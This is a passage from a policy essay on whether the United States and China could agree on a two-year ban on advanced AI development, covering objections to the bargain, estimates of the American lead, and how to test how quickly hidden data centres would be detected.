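Dodge and Hochberg would reject the bargain for the opposite reason. They cite the strategist Colin Gray, who argued that adversaries of this kind can't agree on meaningful limits, and they think the best answer to a sophisticated AI is a better one. The timing table supports them where the lead is short and secret work is fast. But free competition hasn't made the American lead secure either. According to Epoch AI, it has been as short as four months at some point since 2023, even though no ban was in force and export controls applied for most of that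 time.

On these numbers, a two-year ban could still be worthwhile if both countries kept full packages, but only if detection is quick and the restart is no faster than it needs to be. The United States could test the speed of detection before signing by running practice searches for hidden data centres at American sites until the results stopped improving. If the searchers regularly needed more than about four months, the government should postpone the ban or ask for more inspections, because a better restart plan could not compensate for slow detection.
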